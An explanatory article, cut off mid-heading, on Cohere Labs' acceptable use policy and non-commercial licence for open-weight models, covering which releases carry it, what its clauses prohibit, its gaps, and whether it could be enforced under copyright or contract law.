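# Cohere For AI's Acceptable Use Policy for Open-Weight Models

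## What the policy is, which models carry it, and how it has changed

The Cohere Labs Acceptable Use Policy is a one-page list of prohibited uses for certain AI models that the Canadian company Cohere offers for free download. It dates from March 2024, when Cohere's research lab was still called Cohere For AI (C4AI). Anyone who accepts the models' licence also accepts the policy.

Former Google researchers founded Cohere in 2019 to build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and by 2025 the company had raised about $1.5 billion, according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*. Its customers are mainly businesses and governments. Cohere's research lab grew out of for.ai, a collaboration that a group of friends, classmates and engineers started in 2017 to bring newcomers to the field together with experienced researchers. Two of them, Aidan Gomez and Ivan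 Zhang, later co-founded Cohere. The company revived the name in June 2022 for a dedicated research lab, Cohere For AI, and changed it to Cohere Labs in April 2025, according to the history in Cohere Labs' *Shaping the frontier of ML research*. The old initials still appear in the title of the licence and in the file names of the early models.

### Open weights, non-commercial licences and acceptable use policies

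A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the files, run the model without the developer's servers, and train it further. Calling a model open source also implies that its licence allows use for any purpose, including profit. Developers can publish weights on much narrower terms, as Cohere has done with its main language models for most of the period since 2024.

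CC BY-NC 4.0 is a standard licence from the non-profit Creative Commons. "BY" stands for attribution and "NC" for non-commercial. Users may copy, share and adapt the material if they credit its creator, indicate their changes and keep to non-commercial purposes, which the licence defines as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Whether a use qualifies depends on its purpose, so some work by a company's researchers might be allowed, while a charity might not be allowed to sell a product built on the model. The other relevant licence in Cohere's catalogue is Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that permits commercial use and contains no list of prohibited uses.

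An acceptable use policy is a developer's list of prohibited uses for its model. In 2022 Cohere wrote "Best practices for deploying language models" with OpenAI and AI21 Labs. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), cites that document as a sign of emerging norms on use restrictions. Developers who sell access to a model can write the restrictions into customer agreements. They also pass restrictions on through contracts with cloud providers and other distributors, though CRFM found it unclear how far those contracts alter the original policy. Someone who downloads open weights may never sign a customer agreement, so Cohere put the restrictions into the licence. It keeps a separate Usage Policy for its hosted and commercial services.

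### How the model card, the licence and the policy fit together

Command R, the first model to carry the policy, has a page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The page displays a model card, which describes the model and its terms. An early version of Cohere For AI's *Model Card for C4AI Command-R* lists the licence as CC-BY-NC and adds that the model "requires also adhering to C4AI's Acceptable Use Policy", with a link to each document. The file's machine-readable header has only the tag for ordinary CC BY-NC 4.0, so anyone who relied on the tag would miss the policy.

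The first link leads to the C4AI licence, now online as Cohere's *C4AI CC BY NC License*. Nearly all of it is Creative Commons wording. Cohere's main addition is a single sentence at the end, the Acceptable Use Addendum, which the opening paragraph also names as part of the licence. Section 2(a) lets users copy, share and adapt the model, and the addendum makes those permissions subject to compliance with the policy. The addendum also gives the policy's web address and incorporates the policy by reference, so the separate page counts as part of the licence.

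On that page Cohere Labs first asks users to obey all applicable laws. Six prohibitions follow, including ones on violence, harassment, fraud and generating synthetic data for commercial purposes. They apply to Cohere's models and to model derivatives, which are models made from Cohere's, for example by fine-tuning, merging or compressing the weights. Users also may not "allow others" to do anything the policy prohibits.

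The card for Command R+, a larger model from April 2024, has the same arrangement. Cohere Labs requires visitors to accept the licence in an online form before downloading the files.

### Why Cohere chose a non-commercial licence

Soon after Command R came out, a Hugging Face user pointed out that its licence was not open source and asked Cohere to consider Apache. Cohere replied in Hugging Face's *License* thread in March 2024 that it wanted other researchers and developers to experiment and build with the weights, "but specifically for non-commercial purposes". It said it had started from CC BY-NC because Creative Commons licences were "already widely familiar" and had some precedent in machine learning.

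This explains the base licence but not the addendum. Another user in the thread asked what the "acceptable use addendum" was. The closest thing to a rationale is the policy's preamble, where Cohere Labs describes independent and open research as vital for spreading the benefits of generative AI equitably and for assessing its risks. That is a reason to publish weights, but it does little to explain why Cohere chose these six prohibitions.

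A commercial motive is easier to find. On the model card for Command A Translate, a 111-billion-parameter translation model, Cohere Labs refers anyone interested in commercial use to Cohere's sales team. Cohere can give researchers free weights and still sell licences to businesses only if the free licence bars commercial use.

### Which releases carry the policy

The table gives Cohere's main open-weight releases in order of date. "Probable" marks terms for which the evidence is indirect.

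| Release | Date | Type of model | Licence | Does the policy apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | February 2024 | Text, 101 languages | Apache 2.0 | No |
| Command R | March 2024 | Text, 35 billion parameters | C4AI licence | Yes |
| Command R+ | April 2024 | Text, 104 billion | C4AI licence | Yes |
| Aya 23 | May 2024 | Multilingual text | C4AI licence | Yes |
| Command R and Command R+, updated | August 2024 | Text | C4AI licence (probable) | Probable |
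| Aya Expanse | October 2024 | Multilingual text | C4AI licence (probable) | Probable |
| Command R7B | December 2024 | Text | C4AI licence (probable) | Probable |
| Aya Vision | March 2025 | Text and images | C4AI licence (probable) | Probable |
| Command A | March 2025 | Text, 111 billion | C4AI licence (probable) | Probable |
| Command A Reasoning | August 2025 | Text, 111 billion | C4AI licence (probable) | Probable |
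| Command A Translate | August 2025 | Translation, 111 billion | C4AI licence | Yes |
| Tiny Aya | Early 2026 | Text, 70+ languages | C4AI licence (probable) | Probable |
| Transcribe | March 2026 | Speech recognition, 2 billion | Apache 2.0 | No |
| Command A+ | May 2026 | Text and images, 218 billion | Apache 2.0 | No |
| North Mini Code | 2026 | Programming, 30 billion | Apache 2.0 | No |
| Transcribe Arabic | July 2026 | Speech recognition, 2 billion | Apache 2.0 | No |
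| North Micro Vision Instruct | August 2026 | Text and images, 2.4 billion | Apache 2.0 | No |
| North Small Translate | September 2026 | Translation, 218 billion | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Unclear |
| Transcribe 2 and Transcribe 2 Nano | December 2026 | Speech recognition | Apache 2.0 | No |

Two pieces of evidence support the "probable" rows. First, Aya 23 and Command A Translate both carried the policy, and every uncertain release except Tiny Aya came out between those two or in the same month as Command A Translate. Second, VentureBeat described Cohere's models before Command A+ as non-commercial releases under CC BY-NC 4.0. Aya 101 and Transcribe were exceptions, so that description can't settle any single case, and prospective users should rely on the model's own card. Tiny Aya is the least certain because it came out only shortly before Cohere put Transcribe under Apache 2.0.

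### The wording in 2024 and in 2026

An early copy of the licence and the policy is still on Hugging Face. Someone packaged Command R+ as a llamafile, which combines a model with the software that runs it, and copied the text of both Cohere pages into the licence file. The copy has no date, but it includes a banner from Cohere's website announcing Command R+ as the company's new and most powerful model, which places it in spring 2024.

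A user who complied with the 2024 text would comply with today's. The six prohibitions in that copy match the current ones word for word, except that Cohere has since corrected "carring" to "carrying". The first prohibition still lacks a comma between "hate speech" and "self-harm". The policy's title has changed with the lab's name. The addendum in Cohere's current licence now refers to Cohere Labs and gives a new web address for the policy, although the old address still works. The licence's attribution section now uses "URL" instead of "URI".

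Although the two copies match, the policy could have changed temporarily in the two years between them. The wording that accompanied Command R in March may also have been slightly different, because the earlier copy ends with the line "Updated 4 days ago", which means Cohere had edited or republished the page shortly before it was copied. An Aya 23 llamafile on Hugging Face contains what looks like a third copy, but it has the same Command R+ banner and the same "4 days ago", so its packager most likely reused the earlier file. It is good evidence that Aya 23 came with the policy, but not that the wording had stayed the same until Aya 23's release.

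### The split in 2026

Cohere released Command A+ on 20 May 2026 and described it as its most powerful language model yet. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network on any given piece of text, about 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters at a time. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0. Businesses could now use the company's flagship model without paying for a licence, and it no longer came with the acceptable use policy.

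Cohere's stated reasons concerned "sovereignty", its term for customers running AI on their own infrastructure and under their own control. In the press release, Cohere (2026) promised "no licensing restrictions or forced ecosystem dependencies", and co-founder Nick Frosst argued that organisations should be able to "own their intelligence layer instead of renting it". A non-commercial licence would have made little sense for these enterprises and public agencies. Neither announcement mentions the acceptable use policy. Cohere may have decided to drop the prohibitions, or it may simply have picked a standard licence that does not include them.

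This was not Cohere's first release under Apache 2.0, although VentureBeat, citing a post by Gomez, reported that it was. In its March 2024 reply in the Hugging Face thread, Cohere referred to "the Aya model which is Apache 2.0", and Aya 101 was the only Aya model at the time. Cohere also used Apache 2.0 for Transcribe, its first speech recognition model, on 26 March 2026, according to its documentation. The claim is correct if Gomez meant the Command series, the general-purpose language models that Cohere sells to businesses.

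Cohere and Cohere Labs then released more models under Apache 2.0, including an Arabic version of Transcribe from Cohere in July and North Micro Vision Instruct, a small model that handles images, from Cohere Labs in August. Such releases leave out the policy entirely. For example, Cohere Labs' *Model Card for North Mini Code* describes that programming model as an "open weights research release", the phrase the lab uses for Command R+, but the licence line now contains only "Apache 2.0". Cohere also used Apache 2.0 for Transcribe 2 and its smaller Nano version, dated 7 December 2026.

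With North Small Translate, released on 10 September 2026, Cohere went back to restricting weights to research and non-commercial use. The model has the same total and active parameter counts as Command A+ and the same minimum hardware, so size cannot explain the narrower terms. Cohere's *Introducing North Small Translate* (2026) gives no reason for them, but much of the post is a sales pitch. It invites enterprises to consider commercial licences and directs those that want a full translation platform to a product from RWS, the language-services company that helped develop the model. Cohere and RWS most likely wanted to protect that revenue. Command A Translate, Cohere's previous dedicated translation model, was also non-commercial. A business that doesn't want to pay for a licence can still translate with Command A+, though by Cohere's figures each task costs more than seven times as much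 to run ($0.005158 against $0.000676).

North Small Translate is licensed for non-commercial use, but it is less clear whether the acceptable use policy applies to it. The launch post, Cohere's release note and the model's documentation all give the licence as CC BY-NC 4.0 and mention neither the addendum nor the policy. Taken literally, this means the ordinary Creative Commons licence, which has no list of prohibited uses. But Cohere used the same label in the header of the Command R card, and that model's full terms did include the policy, so the label is weak evidence either way. Cohere's *North Small Translate* documentation does place people who use the model through Cohere's servers under the company's commercial agreements, including the separate Usage Policy.

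## What the policy prohibits and what it leaves out

Five of the policy's six prohibitions concern harm to people. The remaining one restricts synthetic data, and it mainly protects Cohere's business.

### Terms that apply throughout

The preamble on open research imposes no duties. The next sentence contains the first, that Cohere Labs expects users "to comply with all applicable local and international laws and regulations". "Expect" is softer than the "may not" that introduces the prohibitions. But since the licence requires compliance with the whole policy, Cohere could argue that any illegal use, such as a hospital running patient records through Command R in violation of privacy law, is a breach. Stanford CRFM found a clause like this in all 30 policies it studied in 2024, and noted that such clauses extend a policy to risks it doesn't list and change as the law changes.

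Users may not "allow others" to use the models for a prohibited purpose, so someone who runs a public chatbot on Command R can breach the policy through what visitors do with it. Cohere Labs doesn't explain what counts as allowing. An operator who knows that visitors are writing threats and does nothing surely allows it, but it's less clear whether one who never looks at the logs does. Only passing on the weights is probably safe, because under Cohere's licence every recipient automatically gets an offer of the same terms from Cohere.

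The prohibitions cover any use "in connection with" the listed conduct, so a use can be prohibited even if the model writes nothing harmful. For example, a fraudster who uses Command R only to sort a list of victims is still using it in connection with fraud.

Neither the policy nor the licence defines "model derivatives". A fine-tuned copy of Command R is a derivative on any ordinary reading, but a separate model trained on Command R's output might not be. Some developers settle this in their licences. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, describes one under which a model trained substantially on another model's output counts as a derivative. Cohere's licence has no such term, and its Creative Commons wording is little help. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of Kurdish speech models, points out that Creative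 Commons wrote its licences for creative works and that no court has decided what counts as a derivative of model weights.

### The five prohibitions on harm

The violence clause prohibits engaging in, promoting or inciting violence, threats, hate speech, self-harm and sexual exploitation, as well as targeting people for characteristics such as race or religion. Posting generated messages that urge attacks on a mosque would breach it, but using Aya to detect and remove such messages would not, since the moderator isn't promoting violence. Cohere Labs makes no exception for fiction, but a thriller about a murder wouldn't normally breach the clause because it doesn't promote the crime.

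The harassment clause also covers "facilitating", a word missing from the violence clause. Someone who builds a tool that writes abusive messages for other people to send is facilitating harassment. The ban on allowing others to use the model for violence would probably cover most facilitation of violence.

The clause on sexual exploitation, harm or abuse prohibits soliciting, creating or distributing child sexual abuse material. A sexualised story about a child would be a clear example. The clause does not ban all sexual content, so erotica about consenting adults is allowed. But it also prohibits "any activities that exploit, abuse, or endanger individuals", which, taken literally, would cover instructions for a home-made bomb. The clause's heading and examples suggest that Cohere Labs had sexual abuse in mind.

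The sensitive information clause covers collecting, disclosing or inferring health, demographic or other private details, for example guessing from a woman's posts whether she is pregnant. It is the only one of the five clauses with an explicit legal exception, since it applies to people who act "without lawful authority or obtaining all rights and consents" that the law requires. The most natural reading is that either lawful authority or the required rights and consents would be enough, so a public health agency with statutory powers would not need each patient's consent, but the clause could also be read more strictly as requiring both.

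The fraud and deception clause is the hardest to interpret. Cohere Labs prohibits "misrepresenting generated content from models as human-created" or letting people create false identities "for malicious purposes, deception, or to cause harm". The listed purposes might limit both prohibitions or only the one on false identities. If they limit only the one on false identities, any attempt to pass off generated content as human-created is a breach.

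A psychologist might tell volunteers that a person wrote a poem generated by Command R, to see whether they rate it more highly, and explain the trick afterwards. If the listed purposes limit only the ban on false identities, she has breached the policy. If they also limit the ban on passing off generated text as human, she may still have breached it, because "deception" is one of those purposes and her experiment depends on it. The choice of reading therefore matters less than it seems, since nearly everyone who passes off generated text as human means to deceive somebody.

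Her better argument rests on the list of methods that follows, which includes spam, phishing, fake reviews, deepfakes, defamation and "intentionally false claims". These all have victims, and a court might read the general words as limited to conduct that does. The list isn't exhaustive, though. The word "intentionally" does protect a user who repeats a model's factual error without noticing it.

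Cohere has worded this rule differently for its customers. Its older *Usage Guidelines* banned presenting raw generated text as human, whatever the motive. Its current Usage Policy bans fake human content only if it is presented in a misleading, deceptive or harmful way.

### Synthetic data for commercial purposes

The policy prohibits "generating synthetic data outputs for commercial purposes", such as training, improving, benchmarking or otherwise developing model derivatives and related products or services. Synthetic data is material that a model generates for use as data, often to train or test another model. Without a restriction, a company could download Command R for free, generate training examples, build a product with them and never pay Cohere.

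The synthetic data clause adds a rule about outputs, which the non-commercial licence lacks. Under the licence alone, a company could argue that Command R's answers are neither the model nor an adaptation of it. Cohere could reply that running the model means copying the weights, which the company may not do for profit. The clause gives Cohere a more direct argument.

The scope of the clause depends on the meaning of "synthetic data outputs", which the policy does not define. If the phrase covers everything a language model writes, a shop that uses the model to generate product descriptions has breached the clause. If it covers only datasets, Cohere would have to rely on the non-commercial licence against the shop. The policy also does not define "commercial purposes", and it omits the word "primarily", which is part of the licence's definition of non-commercial use. A project with both commercial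 and non-commercial aims might therefore satisfy the licence and still breach the policy, unless a court applied the licence's definition to the policy.

Cohere itself reads its non-commercial licence as covering a model's outputs. In *Question*, a Hugging Face thread, the user mrfakename asked whether a non-commercial licence still allowed commercial use of outputs. A staff member replied that the licence "applies to both hosting model as well as using its outputs" and suggested contacting the sales team about exceptions. An older copy of the thread labels the respondent "Cohere For AI org", so the reply predates the lab's change of name. The reply is good evidence of how Cohere understands its terms but weaker evidence of what they mean, because the licence never mentions outputs and treats any understanding not stated in its text as separate from the licence.

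Paying customers face a different restriction. Cohere's Usage Policy has no synthetic data clause, but its *Commercial SaaS Agreement*, last updated in April 2025, bars customers from using outputs to build or train a competing product and from benchmarking Cohere's services. A bank that pays for Cohere's service can therefore generate synthetic complaints to train its own complaint-sorting software, but the open-weight policy bars it from doing the same with the free weights because that use is commercial. A university can benchmark the free weights against rival models for research, though the agreement would forbid it to do so with the hosted service.

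### A worked example: 50,000 question-answer pairs

Suppose a university lab generates 50,000 question-answer pairs with Aya Expanse and publishes them. A software company then trains a customer-service product on the data. The policy applies to Aya Expanse because Cohere Labs' *Aya Expanse 32B* model card requires users to follow it.

The lab may generate the pairs for research. If the company commissioned the dataset, or the lab planned to sell it, the purpose was commercial and the lab breached the clause.

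The policy's wording probably doesn't cover publishing the pairs, because the lab is letting others use the model's output, not the model. Cohere might object if the lab chose a licence that invited commercial use, but without evidence that the lab planned to profit, the licence would be weak grounds for calling its original purpose commercial. A cautious lab could still restrict the dataset to non-commercial use, though Cohere's policy does not require this. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), for example, a research team planned to release its synthetic datasets under a non-commercial licence to match the terms of Persona Hub, a collection it had used.

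The clause is weakest against the act that could cost Cohere the most. It prohibits generating data, but the company only trained on data that someone else had generated, and it may never have downloaded Aya Expanse. Cohere would have to argue that the finished product is itself a "model derivative" and that the company is using it for something the policy prohibits. It's also doubtful whether the terms bind someone who received only outputs, which may not be copyrightable at all, as *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues.

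Cohere would have a much better case if the facts were slightly different. If the company had generated the pairs itself, it would have breached the clause. If the lab had fine-tuned Aya Expanse and the company had sold access to that version, the company would have breached the licence by using a model derivative commercially.

Model developers disagree about what to do with such datasets. *Agaram 2.5B* reports that some of its training data turned out to come from a dataset with a non-commercial licence. The paper defends releasing the model under Apache 2.0 anyway, on the view that a model is not a copy or adaptation of its training data, but concedes that this is "not a settled legal question".

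Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, describe a much stricter rule for their Japanese models. They reject a dataset if they find that its makers used a model without a suitable open-source licence, even if the dataset itself has a permissive one. Because the makers of one popular web dataset had used Meta's Llama to grade pages for educational value, the Japanese team graded the same 450,000 documents again with an Apache-licensed model, then trained a classifier on those grades and ran it over 24.5 billion documents. Under this rule the university's 50,000 pairs would be unusable, whatever licence the lab attached to them.

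### How the policy differs from Cohere's rules for customers

Cohere's Usage Policy, last updated in November 2024, is longer and more specific. The customer guidelines in force in April 2024 already prohibited 46 kinds of use, by Stanford CRFM's count.

| Subject | Usage Policy for customers | Policy for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and controlled substances | Bans activities related to their production, sale, trafficking or marketing | No mention |
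| Cyberattacks | Bans unauthorised access, malware, phishing and spam | Mentions phishing and spam only |
| High-risk automated decisions | Bans automated decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare | No mention |
| Surveillance | Bans illegal surveillance, predictive policing and untargeted scraping of faces | Covers sensitive information only |
| Politics | Bans propaganda, manipulating public opinion and discouraging voting | Covers intentionally false claims and misinformation |
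| Telling users they are talking to an AI | Mandatory for public-facing applications | No duty, but a ban on passing off generated content as human |
| Bypassing safeguards | Bans jailbreaking and prompt injection | No mention |
| Research exceptions | Possible with authorisation or under a disclosure policy | None |

The duty to obey the law rules out some uses that the policy doesn't name. Breaking into a stranger's network and trafficking drugs are illegal almost everywhere, so Cohere Labs hardly needs to list them. But the policy still leaves out some lawful uses that Cohere forbids its customers. A government laboratory could use Command R to help design weapons if the work was legal and non-commercial. Political volunteers could use it to write one-sided campaign material if they kept to the truth, and a university's security team could use it to write malware to test its own network.

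More worryingly, the policy does not address automated decisions. A housing charity could use Aya to reject applicants without human review, unless discrimination or data protection law prevented it. Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* advises against using those models on their own for decisions about housing, employment or financial services. But this is only a recommendation, and Stanford CRFM notes that model cards are not enforceable contracts.

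The disclosure rules also leave a gap. Suppose volunteers run a public advice line on Command R and never mention that it is a chatbot. A paying Cohere customer running the same service would have to tell callers. Under the open-weight policy, the volunteers' silence alone may not count as misrepresentation, though giving the chatbot a human name and photograph probably would.

### The missing exception for safety research

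In the policy's preamble, Cohere Labs says it values risk assessments. These often involve red teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful content, but the policy has no exception for it.

Read carefully, the policy allows much red teaming anyway. A researcher who gets Command R+ to write a phishing email, records the result and deletes the email has not defrauded anyone, and a threat that no one else reads does not incite violence. Other tests are riskier. Creating child sexual abuse material is a breach whatever the purpose, and can also be a crime. Checking whether a model reveals private facts about real people may involve collecting sensitive information without consent. A safety company that uses Command R to generate attack prompts to improve its own product is close to the main case the synthetic data clause covers. Because the prohibitions apply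 to anything "in connection with" the listed conduct, a cautious university lawyer could object even to the tests that a careful reading allows.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven companies, including Cohere, and argued that usage terms were deterring good-faith research. From their own experience and talks with colleagues, they reported that researchers might choose milder tests for fear of reprisals. Account suspension, one of their main concerns, doesn't threaten researchers who have already downloaded a model's weights, and they gave this as a reason Meta's Llama models are popular among red teamers. Cohere's open weights have the same advantage, but researchers using them still face legal uncertainty. Liu and colleagues, writing about use restrictions in general, similarly argue that ambiguous prohibitions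 burden people who try to comply and may discourage research, while people set on misuse can ignore them.

Cohere has been clearer with its customers. Its older guidelines expressly allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks if testers immediately reported any output that broke the rules. The current Usage Policy is narrower, allowing exceptions that Cohere has authorised or that fall under its Responsible Disclosure Policy, which Cohere describes as rules for finding security vulnerabilities under its bug bounty programme. Customers can write to a dedicated address about other safety research, but the open-weight policy doesn't provide one.

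The licence doesn't apply where fair use or another copyright exception already permits what a researcher is doing. But those exceptions vary by country, and few researchers can judge them without a lawyer. An explicit exception would be easier to rely on. Cohere could base one on the standard safe harbour that HackerOne (2026), a security company, published in January 2026 for organisations to authorise good-faith AI testing.

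## Whether Cohere could enforce the policy

Cohere would probably struggle to enforce the policy in court. The policy gets its legal force from a copyright licence, and copyright may not protect model weights at all. Cohere's best case would be against a company that filled in the download form and then used the model commercially, but that case would rest mostly on a checkbox in the form, and the checkbox doesn't cover violence, fraud or harassment.

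### From the download form to the policy

Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-base* includes in its header the form for Tiny Aya, a family of small multilingual models. Visitors enter their name, affiliation and country, and tick a box agreeing to "non-commercial use ONLY". By submitting the form, they also agree to the C4AI licence, which is linked. The form does not mention the acceptable use policy. A visitor can find the prohibitions from the form only by opening the licence, scrolling to its last sentence and following another link. The card itself does name the policy, which confirms that the policy applies to Tiny Aya.

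It is unclear when Cohere introduced these forms. The Command R+ page has one now, but an early copy of Cohere For AI's Command R card has no form settings in its header. Whoever made the copy may have deleted them. If Command R launched without a form, Cohere has no record of the model's first users agreeing to anything.

From the form, the legal chain runs as follows:

1. Under the opening clause of Cohere's licence, people accept the terms by exercising the rights it grants, even if they never saw a form.
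2. The Acceptable Use Addendum makes the rights in Section 2(a) "subject to your compliance" with the policy.
3. Under Section 6(a), a user who breaks the terms loses the rights automatically. Cohere doesn't have to send a warning.
4. Under Section 6(b), the rights return if the user cures the violation within 30 days of discovering it. Cohere can still seek remedies for the violation itself.

The 30-day rule is better suited to violations that a user can fully correct, such as forgetting to credit Cohere. Someone who used Command R to post fake reviews can delete them, but the customers they fooled have already spent their money. The licence doesn't define a cure, so the reviewer could argue that deleting the reviews was enough to get the licence back.

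### Weak points in the wording

Cohere calls the licence "irrevocable", but the permission depends on a web page that Cohere can edit. If the addendum refers to the current version of the page, Cohere could add a ban on military research next year, and a defence laboratory that downloaded Command R in 2024 would lose its permission. "Irrevocable" would then mean very little. A court would more likely hold the laboratory to the version it accepted, because Cohere didn't reserve a right to change the terms. This hasn't mattered so far because the known versions of the policy contain the same prohibitions.

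Cohere may also be misusing the Creative Commons name. Creative Commons lets anyone reuse its licence texts, but those who change the terms, other than by granting extra permissions, may no longer call the result a "Creative Commons" or "CC" licence. Cohere added a restriction and kept the name in the licence's title and on its model cards, which breaks this rule unless Creative Commons agreed to it. That is a trademark matter between the two organisations and wouldn't free users from the licence. It does give users a better excuse for not knowing about the policy, because people who see "CC BY-NC" reasonably expect the standard terms.

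Cohere's labels make the confusion worse. The Tiny Aya card has the same plain "cc-by-nc-4.0" tag as the early Command R card. A person who submitted the form can't easily rely on the tag, because the form links to the full licence. But a user of North Small Translate who saw only Cohere's documentation, which never mentions the policy, would have a strong argument that the policy doesn't apply.

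Section 8(a) is more damaging because it prevents the licence from limiting any use "that could lawfully be made without permission". The clause comes from Creative Commons and is meant to preserve freedoms people already have, such as quoting from a book. But if copyright doesn't protect weights, nobody needs Cohere's permission to use them, so the licence doesn't restrict their use. The policy doesn't either, because the addendum makes it part of the licence.

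Cohere could reply that the addendum should prevail over a general clause because it is more specific. But the two don't conflict, because the addendum limits the permission granted in Section 2(a), and that permission matters only to people who need it.

### Whether copyright protects weights

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US copyright probably doesn't protect weights. Copyright requires a human author, but weights are billions of numbers set by a training algorithm. In March 2025 a US appeals court confirmed the human-author requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a computer-generated picture. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

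Cohere could answer that its staff made creative choices when they selected data and trained the model to match human preferences. Henderson and Lemley consider such choices too remote from the finished weights, and compare them to the instructions a customer gives an artist. A better answer is that weights resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which copyright protects even though hardly anyone can read it. Someone who downloads Command R copies the whole file, just as a software pirate does. But unlike weights, object code is translated from code that a programmer wrote.

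Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, are more confident that developers' terms bind people who build models into applications. They reason that models function like other software components and that courts have enforced open-source conditions. But those cases concerned code that people had written, and the comparison assumes that the law treats models the same way, which is the point in dispute.

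Cohere could also claim copyright in something other than the numbers that make up the weights. It may own copyright in software it wrote to run its models, but users don't need that software. The Command R+ page from Cohere Labs explains how to run the model with Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, none of which belongs to Cohere. Cohere could instead claim that the weights contain copies of training texts it owns. That argument would be risky for Cohere because news publishers sued it in February 2025 for using their articles.

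Two European rulings from November 2025 considered whether model weights contain copies of other people's work, but neither decided whether a developer has copyright in its own weights. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because its weights didn't store them. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that models which had memorised song lyrics did contain copies of them.

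Enforceability could also vary by country. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who see similar difficulties in Canadian and EU law. Cohere's licence doesn't specify a governing law, so a claim against a user in Berlin might be decided under different rules from one against a user in Toronto.

### Whether breaking the policy would infringe copyright

Even if copyright protects weights, Cohere would have to show that the user did something that needs a licence. Downloading a model makes a copy, and under US case law going back to 1993, so does loading it into a computer's memory to run it. But US law lets the owner of a copy of a program make the copies needed to run it. It is unsettled whether weights count as a program and whether someone who downloads them for free owns that copy. If both are true, running Command R needs no licence, and Section 8(a) applies again.

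Cohere would also have to show that the addendum is a condition of the licence and not just a promise. If a user breaks a condition, the licence no longer covers what they did, and the licensor can sue for copyright infringement. Breaking a promise usually gives the licensor only a contract claim.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the most helpful case for Cohere. A company copied free software for model railways and removed the credits that the software's licence required. The appeals court held that the licence terms were conditions, largely because the permission applied "provided that" users followed them. Cohere's "subject to" works in much the same way.

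*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) is much less helpful to Cohere. MDY sold a program that automatically played Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft, and Blizzard's terms prohibited players from using such programs. The court treated the prohibition as a promise. It added that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the violation involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work. Cheating with MDY's program didn't copy or alter the game. The court worried that software companies could otherwise turn any behaviour they disliked into copyright infringement.

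Most of Cohere's policy concerns harms that don't come from copying the weights, such as those caused by using an unmodified copy of Command R to write phishing emails. Cohere would have a better claim against someone who fine-tuned the model to write threats and published the result, because adapting and sharing the weights would be part of the violation.

Automatic termination is Cohere's best reply to *MDY*. Once the phisher breaks the policy, the licence ends, and each later run of the model copies it without permission. A court might accept this argument, but it would give Cohere the power that the judges in *MDY* worried about.

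### Whether Cohere could sue for breach of contract

A contract claim doesn't require copyright. US courts generally ask only whether users had reasonable notice of the terms, which Henderson and Lemley describe as a low bar. The form is good evidence of a contract because it links to the licence, and someone who gave a name and submitted it would find it hard to deny agreeing to the terms.

However, the user agreed to the whole licence, including Section 8(a), so if weights have no copyright, the contract itself leaves every use of them unrestricted. The checkbox may avoid this problem because it is a direct promise to use the model only non-commercially, and under Section 7 any agreement outside the licence is independent of it. Cohere could therefore sue a company for selling a product built on Tiny Aya even if its claim under the licence failed. It has no similar promise from users about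 harassment or fraud. Adding a second checkbox for the policy would be an easy improvement.

US copyright law can also override contract claims that amount to copyright under another name. Courts differ on how often it does. Many follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), under which contract claims almost always survive. But in *Genius v. Google* (2022), a New York appeals court rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. The website didn't own the lyrics and was trying to control copying by contract. A California judge went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), ruling that a platform could not use mass-market terms to create a private copyright system.

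Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to survive this test more often than restrictions on competition, because rules against deception or impersonation do more than control copying. They quote Cohere's synthetic data clause in a table of terms that limit competition or reverse engineering. Such terms also risk a finding of copyright misuse, a doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce a copyright whose owner uses it to suppress competition. The synthetic data clause may therefore be among the hardest to defend, although it does the most for Cohere's business.

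If a company uses Command R commercially, Cohere can ask for damages equal to the licence fee it would have charged, but it is hard to see what Cohere has lost if a stranger uses the model to harass a neighbour.

### Whom the terms bind after redistribution

Cohere's case for enforcing the policy gets weaker as a model changes hands. The table assumes that copyright protects weights and that the person has done something that needs a licence. If either assumption were false, the copyright column would be "no" throughout.

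| How someone gets access | Could Cohere sue for infringement? | Could Cohere sue for breach of contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the model through Cohere's form | Yes | Yes, subject to Section 8(a) |
| Downloads a copy that still has Cohere's licence | Yes | Perhaps, if the terms were easy to see |
| Downloads a copy that someone relabelled "MIT" | Yes, even if they didn't know the real terms | Probably not |
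| Uses a chatbot that someone else runs on the model | Probably not | Probably not |
| Receives only text that the model generated | Probably not | Probably not |

The licence avoids one problem that affects some other open-weight licences. Stanford CRFM cites an argument that developers can't sue downstream users, because those users got their licence from someone else. Cohere licenses each recipient directly and doesn't allow sublicensing, so a person who relabels Command R as MIT-licensed can't give others the right to sell it.

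People who share the model must keep Cohere's notices and link to its licence. Those who publish a fine-tuned version may choose a different licence for their own contributions, as long as it doesn't prevent others from complying with Cohere's.

### How often licence terms disappear

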